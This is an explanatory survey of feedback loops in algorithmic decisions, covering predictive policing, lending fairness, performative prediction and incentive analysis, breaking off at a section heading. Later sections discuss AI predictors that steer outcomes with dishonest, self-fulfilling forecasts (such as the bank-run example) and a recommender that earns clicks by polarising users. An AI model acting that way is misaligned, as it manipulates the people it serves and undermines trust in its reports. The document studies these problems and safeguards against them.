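Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates differ even slightly, the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the correct share for the quieter neighbourhood is 48 percent, but its share in the model eventually falls to zero. This can take a very long time. If each neighbourhood starts with ten balls and chance is ignored, the quieter one still gets about 35 percent of patrols after some 15,000 recorded crimes. So for similar neighbourhoods,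 the starting records and early luck matter more in practice than the final limit.

Residents also report crimes, and because these reports do not depend on where the police are, they weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. Suppose reports and police discoveries carry equal weight and both follow the true crime rates. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the quieter neighbourhood ends up with 46 percent of patrols, close to the correct 48. With rates of 10 and 30 percent, it gets 18 percent when it should get 25. The error is larger where the rates differ more, which Ensign and colleagues point out is where a forecast would be most useful.

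### Correcting the records

Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. When the officer finds a crime in A, the system keeps the record with a probability equal to B's current share of patrols, and it keeps a record from B with a probability equal to A's share. On the first day of the example, the expected number of new balls becomes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 for A and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B. The new records reflect the equal crime rates, and the urn converges on the right proportions. The system does not need to discard reported crimes, but it has to count all of those from the neighbourhood that the officer did not visit.

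Ensign and colleagues tested this with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for a 2016 study. The two areas with the most police records had 609 and 379 incidents, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated drug use in these three areas, based on public-health surveys, was 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents per day. The area with the most records therefore had 87 times as many as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

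In simulations of 1,000 days, the uncorrected urn ended up sending all patrols to the busiest area. The correct share for that area was 57 percent when paired with the second area and 61 percent with the random one. The corrected urn approached these shares. Ensign and colleagues then ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, on the same data. Its patrol shares swung widely and did not settle on the correct values. With corrected inputs, the shares were still noisy but varied around the correct values.

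The correction assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reported crime does not meet this assumption. If A and B had equal crime but officers were twice as likely to record an offence in A, the corrected system would estimate that A had twice as much crime. The correction removes the effect of where the police go, but not any bias in what they do there.

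### Sorting the loops

These models differ in what a decision changes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback loops using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that affect what they predict, describes these categories. The examples below come mostly from the cases in this report.

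| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | How large each group is in the data | Customers from a badly served group leave |
| Individual | A person's own characteristics | A new employee learns on the job |
| Feature | A recorded feature that later decisions use | A default lowers a credit score |
| Model | Which cases the training data include | Police record crime where they patrol |
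| Outcome | The outcome that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
| Adversarial | How people respond to the rule | Applicants pad their contributions |

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a one-step model of the sampling loop, in which the number of customers a business has from a group depends on how many it had before, what share of them it keeps and how many new ones arrive. Liu and colleagues' lending model describes a feature loop, though a lower score can also accompany real financial trouble, which would make it an individual loop as well. Several loops can run in one system. Lending also has a model loop, because a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

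Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback can preserve, strengthen, or reduce a bias. For instance, in the lending example, equal lending rates raised group A's mean score more than profit-seeking did when the group made up 40 percent of the population.

### Drawing the loop as a causal graph

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) redraws models like these as causal graphs, with a separate copy of each variable for each period. In the lending case, this year's score affects both the bank's decision and whether the person repays. The decision and the repayment then affect next year's score. A new lending rule replaces the equation that turns scores into decisions, rather than setting the decision to the same value for everyone. Creager and colleagues call this a policy intervention.

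If the equations are known, a researcher can simulate the graph to see how much a conclusion depends on each assumption. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged, but they say that it may lower the score slightly and that the model can accommodate this. Suppose a rejection lowers the score by 10 points, which means adding an arrow from rejection to next year's score. If group A is 25 percent of the population, equal lending rates now raise its mean score by 5 points and profit-seeking raises it by 2.5. Under the original assumption, profit-seeking raised it more, by 10.5 points compared with 9. If A is 18 percent of the population, equal lending rates still lower its mean score, by 5 points.

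Usually the bank does not know the equations and has to estimate the effect of a new rule from records made under the old one, which is called off-policy estimation. Suppose a group has 100 people with high scores, 90 percent of whom would repay, and 100 people with low scores, 60 percent of whom would repay. Under the old rule, the bank lent to 90 of the high scorers and 20 of the low scorers. It wants to know what would happen if it lent to everyone.

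The old borrowers' scores rose by 40 points on average, but this is a poor forecast for a new lending rule because most of those borrowers had high scores. In the graph, the score affects both the decision and repayment, so the bank should estimate the effect of a loan separately for each score, then weight the results by how many people with each score the new rule would accept. High scorers gain 52.5 points on average and low scorers lose 15, so lending to everyone would raise the mean by about 19 points.

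This calculation places two demands on the data:

- The records have to include everything that influenced both the decision and the repayment. Suppose the 20 low scorers got loans because a loan officer knew them to be reliable, and 80 percent of them repaid. Their scores rose by 30 points on average, so the bank would forecast a gain of 41 points from lending to everyone. The true figure is still 19, because the other low scorers are riskier.
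- The old rule must have accepted some people of every kind whom the new rule would accept. If the bank had never lent to low scorers, its records would say nothing about what a loan does to them.

Automation makes one of these requirements easier to meet and the other harder. When a program decides by score alone, the records contain everything that influenced its decisions. But if the program uses a fixed cutoff, no one below it gets a loan, so the bank can't see how those people would have done.

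The police example has the same structure. Recorded crime depends on both actual crime and patrols, and it determines where officers patrol next. Ensign and colleagues' correction uses the known probability of sending an officer to each neighbourhood to undo the effect of patrols on the records. It works only if that probability is above zero in every neighbourhood.

Creager and colleagues report that causal modelling improved both the estimates and the choice of policy in an experiment on this kind of fairness problem. But a graph does not supply missing data. If the bank leaves the loan officer's knowledge out of its graph, the forecast of 41 points will look sound even if it is wrong.

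### Evidence from real populations

There is better evidence that people respond to rules than there is about how rules affect groups. Podimata cites six studies from economics, computer science and public policy that document people adapting to rules, including Björkegren and colleagues' experiment in Kenya. These studies support the general premise of social burden models, that people adapt, but they do not measure the costs black and white borrowers face when they try to raise their credit scores.

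To study effects over time, the main studies above combine real starting data with invented dynamics. Liu and colleagues had real scores and repayment rates but chose the score changes. Ensign and colleagues had real police records but simulated the crimes and the patrols, and Milli and colleagues had real scores but assumed the costs. Their conclusions about what *can* happen are sound given the assumptions, and the policing simulation is hard to dismiss because the gap between the Oakland records and the survey estimates existed before the simulation. These papers cannot show whether a particular bank's fairness policy has lowered anyone's score.

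More recent work has not settled the question. Góis and colleagues' 2026 tests used simulated outcomes, as Horowitz and Rosenfeld's did in 2023. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works, concluded that practitioners still lack a straightforward way to judge how strongly a model affects the people it is used on, and proposed a framework for doing so.

Field experiments are possible in principle. Mohler and others, who developed the forecasting model behind PredPol, published randomised field trials of predictive policing in 2015. In lending, a bank could vary its cutoff slightly at random, as Harris and colleagues suggested for estimating the effects of features, and compare the credit scores of similar people a year or two later. The bank could then replace the assumed 75 and 150 points with measured effects for people near the cutoff. It would learn little about people far below the cutoff,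 whom equal lending rates harmed most in the example.

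## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

In Liu and colleagues' lending model, a loan changes a borrower's credit score, but the bank's estimate of her risk has no effect on whether she repays. In practice, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge her a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that influence their own target, called performative predictions. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" carries out an act instead of describing one. A prediction can also make itself less accurate. If a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

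Economists debated the problem long before machine learning researchers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a published forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it. If R has no jumps, R(p) must equal p for at least one p, and a forecaster who publishes that value will be right.

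The argument fails if the outcome can jump when the forecast changes slightly. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the published chance of a jam is 50 percent or more, and take it otherwise. The road is then empty after any forecast of 50 percent or more and jammed after any lower one, so no forecast is right.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine learning usually fits a model to one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that follows from deploying a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model to θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss ℓ on the data that its own deployment produces:

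PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model θ_S is the best fit to the data from its own deployment:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E_{Z ~ D(θ_S)} ℓ(Z; θ)

We compare models on data fixed at D(θ_S) when defining stability, but let the data change with the model when defining optimality.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a video service forecasts how many minutes a day a typical user will watch, and uses that forecast, θ, to set how long autoplay runs. A higher forecast keeps videos playing longer, so people watch more and their viewing times vary less. Suppose the average viewing time is 10 + 0.5θ minutes and the variance is 100 − 2θ. If the service measures its error as the squared difference between the forecast and what a user watches, the average error is the variance plus the square of the gap between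 the forecast and the average viewing time.

| Forecast θ | Average minutes watched | Variance | Squared gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 15 | 80 | 25 | 105 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 70 | 6.25 | 76.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 22 | 21 | 56 | 1 | 57 |
| 24 | 22 | 52 | 4 | 56 |
| 26 | 23 | 48 | 9 | 57 |

If the service starts with a forecast of 0 and keeps retraining, it sees an average of 10 and forecasts 10, then sees 15 and forecasts 15, then 17.5, and so on towards 20. A forecast of 20 is stable because it equals the average it produces. But the performative risk, (100 − 2θ) + (10 − 0.5θ)², is lowest at θ = 24, where its derivative, 0.5θ − 12, is zero. Users then watch 22 minutes on average, so the optimal forecast is two minutes too high. It still has lower risk than the stable forecast because a higher forecast makes users easier to predict.

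Correcting the forecast to 22 would not keep the lower variance, because publishing 22 would again change what people watch. The calculation also leaves out whether users wanted to spend the extra time.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of replacing one model with another into two parts. Learning is the change in error on the present data, and steering is the further change in error that comes from the new model's effect on the data. Replacing the forecast of 20 minutes with 24 raises the error on the present data from 60 to 76, because the forecast is now four minutes too high. People's viewing then shifts, which lowers the error from 76 to 56.

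A service that checks its forecast of 20 against its own records will find no error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that data from one deployment is enough to confirm that a model is stable, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform once deployed.

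### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model. It uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The paper measures this with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
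- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how quickly its slope can change when the model or the data change.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the sensitivity ε has to be below 1. In the video example, the sensitivity is about 0.5, so the distance to 20 halves each round.

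Retraining may not converge if the condition fails. Suppose that users cut back when the forecast θ is high, so that their average use is 50 − θ. The sensitivity is then 1, and a service that starts with a forecast of 0 and keeps resetting it to the latest average will alternate between 50 and 0 without ever reaching the stable forecast of 25.

Retraining can also fail to converge when the model's influence on outcomes is very weak, if the loss is not strongly convex. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y is ε times θ, and the loss is proportional to y times θ. Deploying θ = 1 makes y slightly positive, so retraining picks −1, which makes y slightly negative, so retraining picks 1 again. The model keeps jumping between the two extremes for any ε above zero. When the data is fixed, strong convexity mostly affects how fast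 training converges.

Under strong convexity and a limit on how fast the loss changes with the data, every stable model lies close to every optimal one, and the distance between them shrinks as the sensitivity falls. Retraining is then a reasonable way to find a good model. Finding the optimum directly is harder, because the performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss and the distribution map are well behaved.

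All of this assumes that the distribution map depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model at two different times gives the same data distribution. The lending example in the previous section breaks this assumption, because a borrower who defaulted last year starts this year with a lower score. Kehrenberg and colleagues' survey covers extensions in which the environment has a state.

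### Strategic classification as a special case

In strategic classification, the distribution map has a known form. To draw a person from D(θ), we take someone from the original population, compute her best response to the rule θ, and pair her new features with her original outcome. The institution in the 2016 game commits to a rule and anticipates the responses, so its best rule is the performatively optimal one.

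In the example with 100 applicants, the error-free cutoff of 60 is performatively optimal, and the stable cutoffs are the Nash equilibria, which run from 50 to 60. A company that reached a cutoff of 50 by retraining would therefore have no reason in its data to raise it to 60.

Perdomo and colleagues obtained the first guarantee that retraining can overcome strategic responses. Instead of assuming a cost function, they limit how much the data can shift when the model changes. Podimata sees this as the main difference from other models in the field, which start from what people want. But the guarantee excludes much of the earlier work. It requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, which rules out counting wrong decisions, and the data can change too abruptly when many people move exactly to a cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues' simulation uses a credit score instead of a cutoff. People shift features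 such as the number of open credit lines in proportion to the score's weights, and nobody's chance of default changes.

A distribution map can also represent improvement, since the outcome may change along with the features, but it does not include a population with no rule at all. *Performative Prediction* compares deployed models with each other, and *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework therefore cannot define the effect of deploying a model as opposed to not deploying it. Miller and colleagues' I(f), the average improvement that a rule causes, is such an effect, so anyone using the framework to judge incentives has to add the case with no rule.

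### Measuring what a prediction does

To choose a good model before deploying it, an institution needs to know how outcomes respond to predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when ordinary records can reveal this. They want to know the average outcome for people with features x if the institution intervened to give them the prediction ŷ:

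M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

The "do" marks an intervention. With M, an institution could plug in the predictions of any new model and read off the outcomes.

Suppose a lender predicts that a borrower will miss ŷ payments and charges more interest when ŷ is higher. Borrowers miss Y = x + 0.5ŷ payments on average, where x measures financial strain. The lender currently predicts ŷ = x, so its records show Y = 1.5x. The records would look the same if predictions had no effect and strain alone led borrowers to miss 1.5x payments. The lender then retrains its model on these records and predicts 1.5x. This forecast would be right if predictions had no effect, but the higher interest rates raise missed payments to 1.75x.

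More data from the same model would not help, because everyone with the same x got the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of a prediction is not identifiable in general when the deployed model is a fixed function of the features. They also prove that a forecaster who ignores the effect makes an extra error that grows with the strength of the effect and with the distance between the old and new predictions. They describe three situations in which the records are enough:

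- The predictions contain some randomness. If the lender had randomly raised or lowered each prediction by 1, then among borrowers with the same x, those with the higher prediction would have missed one more payment on average. Some institutions already add noise for privacy or fairness.
- The deployed model is overparameterised, which means that it has more flexibility than the problem requires. Suppose strain affects missed payments along a straight line, while the lender's model has bends in it. If missed payments follow the bends, they must be responding to the prediction.
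- The predictions are discrete. Suppose the lender predicts either 2 or 4 missed payments, and switches at x = 3. Borrowers just below and just above 3 are almost identical, so if missed payments jump by 1 at that point, the prediction caused the jump.

The first method relies on chance, while the other two rely on an assumption about how features affect outcomes. If strain itself had a sudden effect at x = 3, for example because borrowers above that level lose a state benefit, the lender would attribute that effect to its own prediction.

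Each method requires the lender to have stored the prediction each borrower received, but records often contain only features and outcomes. When the lender changes its model, the relation between strain and missed payments shifts in these records with no visible cause. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore ask institutions to record predictions as a standard part of their data.

This setting complements strategic classification. Here predictions affect outcomes but not features, whereas in strategic classification applicants change their features and, in most models, their outcomes stay the same. A hiring filter could change both features and outcomes. The setting also leaves out spillovers between people, such as a traffic jam that forms because a service sent thousands of drivers down the same road.

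### Accurate forecasts that tell people nothing

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returns to Morgenstern's question and asks whether someone can efficiently find accurate forecasts, not only prove that they exist. His standard of accuracy is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Multicalibration requires the same within each of many groups of people.

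Perdomo proves that multicalibrated forecasts are always achievable however predictions influence outcomes, even if that influence has jumps, as long as the outcomes stay within some range. His method builds a single predictor, which chooses its forecasts partly at random, by combining the outputs of existing algorithms that keep a sequence of forecasts calibrated even if an opponent picks the outcomes.

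Choosing the forecast at random helps even on the road for which no single forecast is right. Suppose a service publishes a 49.9 percent chance of a jam on a random half of days and 50 percent on the rest. The road jams every time the service publishes 49.9 and stays empty every time it publishes 50. Jams therefore occur on half of all days, about as often as the forecasts imply, so the forecasts pass a test that treats the two figures as the same. A driver learns from the forecast only that the road is jammed about half the time.

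Perdomo's multicalibrated predictors are also performatively stable, but he proves that in some settings they explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest performative risk of any predictor. In a school, for example, teachers might give each student attention in line with a published chance of graduating, so that the student's real chance equals the published one. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the student graduates and 0 if not.

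| Forecast for every student | Share who graduate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first has the largest error that any model could have in this school. Minimising performative risk would avoid that forecast, though it would not favour a school where everyone graduates over one where nobody does. Perdomo notes that the loss function can include a preference between outcomes, for instance by rewarding a predictor for every graduate. The predictor's designers would then be openly trying to raise the graduation rate.

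Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the prediction turns out wrong, which may be what the schools want. An evaluation based only on accuracy would count a warning that helped a student graduate as a mistake.

### Oracles and self-fulfilling answers

AI safety researchers found the same problem in a proposal to make powerful AI systems safer by building them as oracles, which answer questions and do not pursue goals of their own. Because people act on an oracle's answers, training that rewards accuracy may also reward answers that bring about an outcome that is easy to predict.

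Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle in 2017. On randomly chosen occasions, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and only the hidden answers receive a score. Since nobody reads a scored answer, the oracle cannot raise its score by influencing readers. The best answer is therefore an estimate of what would happen if nobody read it.

Suppose that users of the video service watch 10 minutes on average without a forecast, but would watch 15 if the service used a forecast of 10. A counterfactual oracle would answer 10, which is correct only for the world without a forecast. An answer of this kind is useful to a health official who wants to know how an epidemic would develop without a warning, but not to a driver who wants to know how busy the road will be. The same estimate, of the outcome without deployment, is the baseline predictor in *Evaluating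 and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, which notes that this predictor does not minimise performative risk.

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the characters argue over whether a machine built only to predict well would come to favour self-fulfilling forecasts, even if nobody intended it to. The story contains no mathematics and appeared a few months before Perdomo and colleagues' paper.

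*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) treats such predictions mathematically. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probabilities she reports and what then happens. It is strictly proper if, when reports cannot affect events, her expected score is highest only when she reports what she believes. Squared error gives one such rule. Another is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is also the usual training objective for language models.

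Oesterheld and colleagues call a report honest if it matches the forecaster's belief after she takes its influence into account. Such a report is a fixed point, the same kind of forecast that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon looked for. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which a unique honest report exists but another report gets a higher score. This can happen even if the world dampens the influence of reports. If a smooth random process determines how outcomes respond to reports, the best report is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

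In the video example, raising the forecast by a minute from its stable value of 20 opens a gap of only half a minute, which adds 0.25 to the error, while the variance falls by 2. A small departure from honesty always lowers the score very little, because the score is flat at its peak, but moving the world a little can raise the score in proportion to the move. Honesty is best only if the two effects happen to balance exactly, or if the forecast has no influence.

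Their example of a newspaper that uses AI to forecast a bank run shows what can be at stake. Readers withdraw money if a run seems likely, so the chance of a run depends on the published probability p:

f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)·(p − 0.6)·(p − 0.9)

The honest reports are 10, 60 and 90 percent. Working out the expected squared error from this formula gives the following:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
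|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Reporting that a run is certain gets the best score. That report is dishonest, because it overstates the chance of a run by more than five percentage points, and it almost always causes the run. Among honest reports, a 10 percent chance of a run scores the same as a 90 percent chance.

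For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scoring rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as we like, if there is a limit on how strongly reports influence events. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1,

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p) / G″(p)

so the designer needs a G whose curvature is large compared with its slope. If G(p) = e^(kp), the ratio is 1/k, and a large k makes the dishonesty small. With k = 50, the newspaper's best report is about 93 percent, and the actual chance of a run is about 92 percent. The mirror image, e^(−kp), has its best report at about 9 percent, with an actual chance just under 10. Both rules make the newspaper's forecast almost honest, and one of them leads to a bank run. With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove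 that no scoring rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small. In their simulations with squared error, reports were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percent, though these were toy settings.

### Training that ignores its own influence

Oesterheld and colleagues also look at training methods that do not reward influence. Repeated retraining is one, because it fits each new model to data that are already fixed. A companion post, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), examines a version for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps that reduce its error. A stop-gradient treats a quantity as a constant when computing the next step. Applying it to the distribution of outcomes makes each step move the forecast towards what happened, without accounting for how the forecast affected it.

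In the video example, the slope of the error at a forecast of 20 is zero if we hold users' behaviour constant, so training stops there. If we include the change in behaviour, the slope is −2, and training continues to 24. Perdomo and colleagues had analysed the first procedure as repeated gradient descent and proved that it reaches the stable point under conditions similar to those for retraining. The link between the fields came partly from a colleague who, according to the companion post's acknowledgements, told its writers about the performative prediction literature. Perdomo's 2025 paper in turn cites Oesterheld and colleagues.

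With a stop-gradient, training no longer rewards the model for influencing the outcome, but its forecasts still influence it. If the newspaper's first forecast of a bank run is 55 percent, training lowers it to 10 percent, and if it is 65 percent, training raises it to 90 percent. Each final forecast matches the probability of a run once it is published, and which one training reaches depends on the first forecast.

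*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in one design, called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from prior assumptions and a fixed dataset. A scaffold around the Predictor, written in ordinary code that people can audit, controls whether each prediction is released.

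The design treats a released prediction as a separate variable from the Predictor's estimate. The Predictor learns to answer questions about interventions, such as how likely a bank run would be if the scaffold published a 90 percent chance of one. Setting the published number by intervention can change the Predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past. This prevents the Predictor from treating a decision to publish a forecast of a run as evidence that the bank was already in trouble, although learning that experts had forecast a run would be such evidence.

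Bengio and colleagues then require that a released prediction q agree with the Predictor's own estimate of what follows from releasing it:

q = Q(y | x, do(the released prediction is q))

The newspaper's forecast has three solutions. The scaffold, not the Predictor, chooses among them using explicit criteria that can include safety, and in this case it could pick 10 percent. If there is no solution, as with the jammed road, the scaffold can release the prediction that comes closest to being one.

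A guardrail compares the chance of a harm if the scaffold releases a prediction with the chance if it releases nothing. The original performative prediction framework lacks this comparison with no deployment. Suppose the chance of a run is 10 percent without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of 90 percent would raise it to 90 percent. The log-odds of a run, the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, would then rise from −2.2 to 2.2. If the limit on the increase is 1, the scaffold withholds the forecast. A forecast of 10 percent would leave the chance unchanged, so it passes.

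### Keeping consequences out of the training signal

The Predictor can forecast consequences, but its training must not reward or select it because of them. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, and also choosing between finished models by their live error. Suppose the video service has two finished versions of its model, one that forecasts 20 and one that forecasts 24. On existing data from the stable point, the first has an error of 60 and the second has an error of 76. In live tests, the first still has an error of 60, but the second has an error of 56. A team that keeps the version with the lower live error will choose the forecast that steers users, even though neither training run rewarded steering. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection and allow only tests on fixed data.

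Requiring accurate forecasts would not by itself stop a predictor from steering the outcome. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of an upward move equals the published forecast whenever that forecast is between one quarter and three quarters, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore bring the number to any target, such as 5, by forecasting a likely rise when the number is below 5 and a likely fall when it is above 5.

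To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance. It requires the training process to treat versions of future events alike when they differ only by a relabelling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor that satisfies the same condition, as the Bayesian posterior does, must pull as strongly towards −5 as towards 5, so it cannot favour 5. It could still favour 0, because relabelling up as down leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the requirement is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour.

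The design also assumes that the Predictor can learn the effects of releasing a prediction. The mechanisms that govern future events must already operate in past data, although that data may contain nothing like a widely trusted AI forecast. And if the recorded features always determined past predictions, several accounts of the predictions' effect would fit the data, as they did for the lender. The posterior should then spread its probability over those accounts. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small cases in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Effects observed after deployment can enter only as ordinary records in a later training run.

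Their safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit despite the guardrail. They group possible Predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. Then

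chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The proof is short once we grant that C exists, but we can't directly compute either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages for each user. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

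The theorem rightly does not assume that errors are independent, since a single flaw in a neural network, such as a tendency to underrate risk whenever a user sounds calm, could produce thousands of matching errors at once. The paper suggests searching for dangerous Predictors at a given level of loss, which can refute the claim that they are rare but cannot establish it. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, several Predictors whose forecasts influence one another, or agents built on top of a Predictor. The design also requires the guardrail to be adequate when the Predictor is perfectly honest, because many releases that are each acceptable could add up to harm.

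The argument from rarity doesn't apply well to the bank run, because one published number could cause it. The guardrail would have to predict the effect of that one release correctly. That effect is the quantity M(x, ŷ) in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' work, and learning it requires records of earlier forecasts and what followed them.

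## Learning systems that gain by changing their users or data

Applicants change their features because the company's filter decides something they care about. A learning system can also score better by changing things, including the people it serves and the data used to judge it. Miller and colleagues point to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) for an analysis of the system's incentives. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark the system's decision and reward, to identify which variables a system would benefit from observing and which from changing.

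### When influencing a variable pays

The 2019 definition counts too much as an incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess program, which would gain if its opponent resigned at once. Under the 2019 definition it has an incentive to bring this about, although no move would do so. Their paper narrows the definition to variables that the decision can affect, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call the narrower concept an instrumental control incentive. A system has one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which

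E[U_{X_d} | context] ≠ E[U | context]

A policy is the system's rule for choosing a decision based on the context it observes. U is the reward it gets by following an optimal policy. U_{X_d} is the reward it would get if X alone took the value it would have under decision d, while the system's actual decision stayed the same.

In an invented example, a recommender earns a reward for each click a user makes over the next week, and inflammatory posts polarise users but calm ones do not. A moderate user clicks 3 times after a calm post and 2 times after an inflammatory one, while a polarised user clicks 6 times after an inflammatory post. The best policy is to show the inflammatory post, which polarises the user and earns 6 clicks instead of 3. If the user's opinion had stayed as the calm post would have left it, the inflammatory post would have earned only 2 clicks, so the change in opinion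 is the only reason to choose it. Because 2 differs from 6, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

Everitt and colleagues derive a test that does not need these numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X, meaning that some choice of numbers produces it, if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. The path does not guarantee the incentive, because if polarised users also clicked twice on inflammatory posts, the path would still be there but the incentive would not. The test also cannot compare the strength of two incentives.

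Everitt and colleagues propose removing the user's opinion from the causal path between the recommender's choice of post and its reward. The reward would be the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the user as she originally was, rather than her actual clicks. The calm post now earns 3 and the inflammatory one 2, so the recommender shows the calm post. This works only if the prediction leaves out the effect of earlier posts, and they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the service offered it alone. Such training would be difficult for a company whose records all come from long-time users.

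Anyone who uses the test needs causal knowledge, as the designer does in Miller and colleagues' theorem. Carey and colleagues cite that paper for the point that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. Everitt and colleagues reply that the problem is partly eased for AI systems, because many arrows follow from how the designers built the system and its reward. That covers the arrow from clicks to reward, which the company wrote itself, but not the arrow from posts to opinions. A designer who is unsure about an arrow can still include it. Extra arrows can add paths but never remove them, so the designer may find an incentive that isn't there but won't miss a real one. Including doubtful arrows doesn't help the company that wants its filter to raise skill, because it needs to know that an effect exists.

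The same paper applies its diagrams to fairness. In its example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades, but gender does not affect grades. The predictor therefore has a "response incentive" on race, meaning that under every optimal policy, the predictions would change if the applicant's race had been different. Fairness researchers call a policy that depends on a sensitive attribute in this way counterfactually unfair. The predictor has no response incentive on gender. Removing the high school from the inputs removes the incentive on race, but presumably makes the predictions less accurate.

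### Incentives that ordinary training hides

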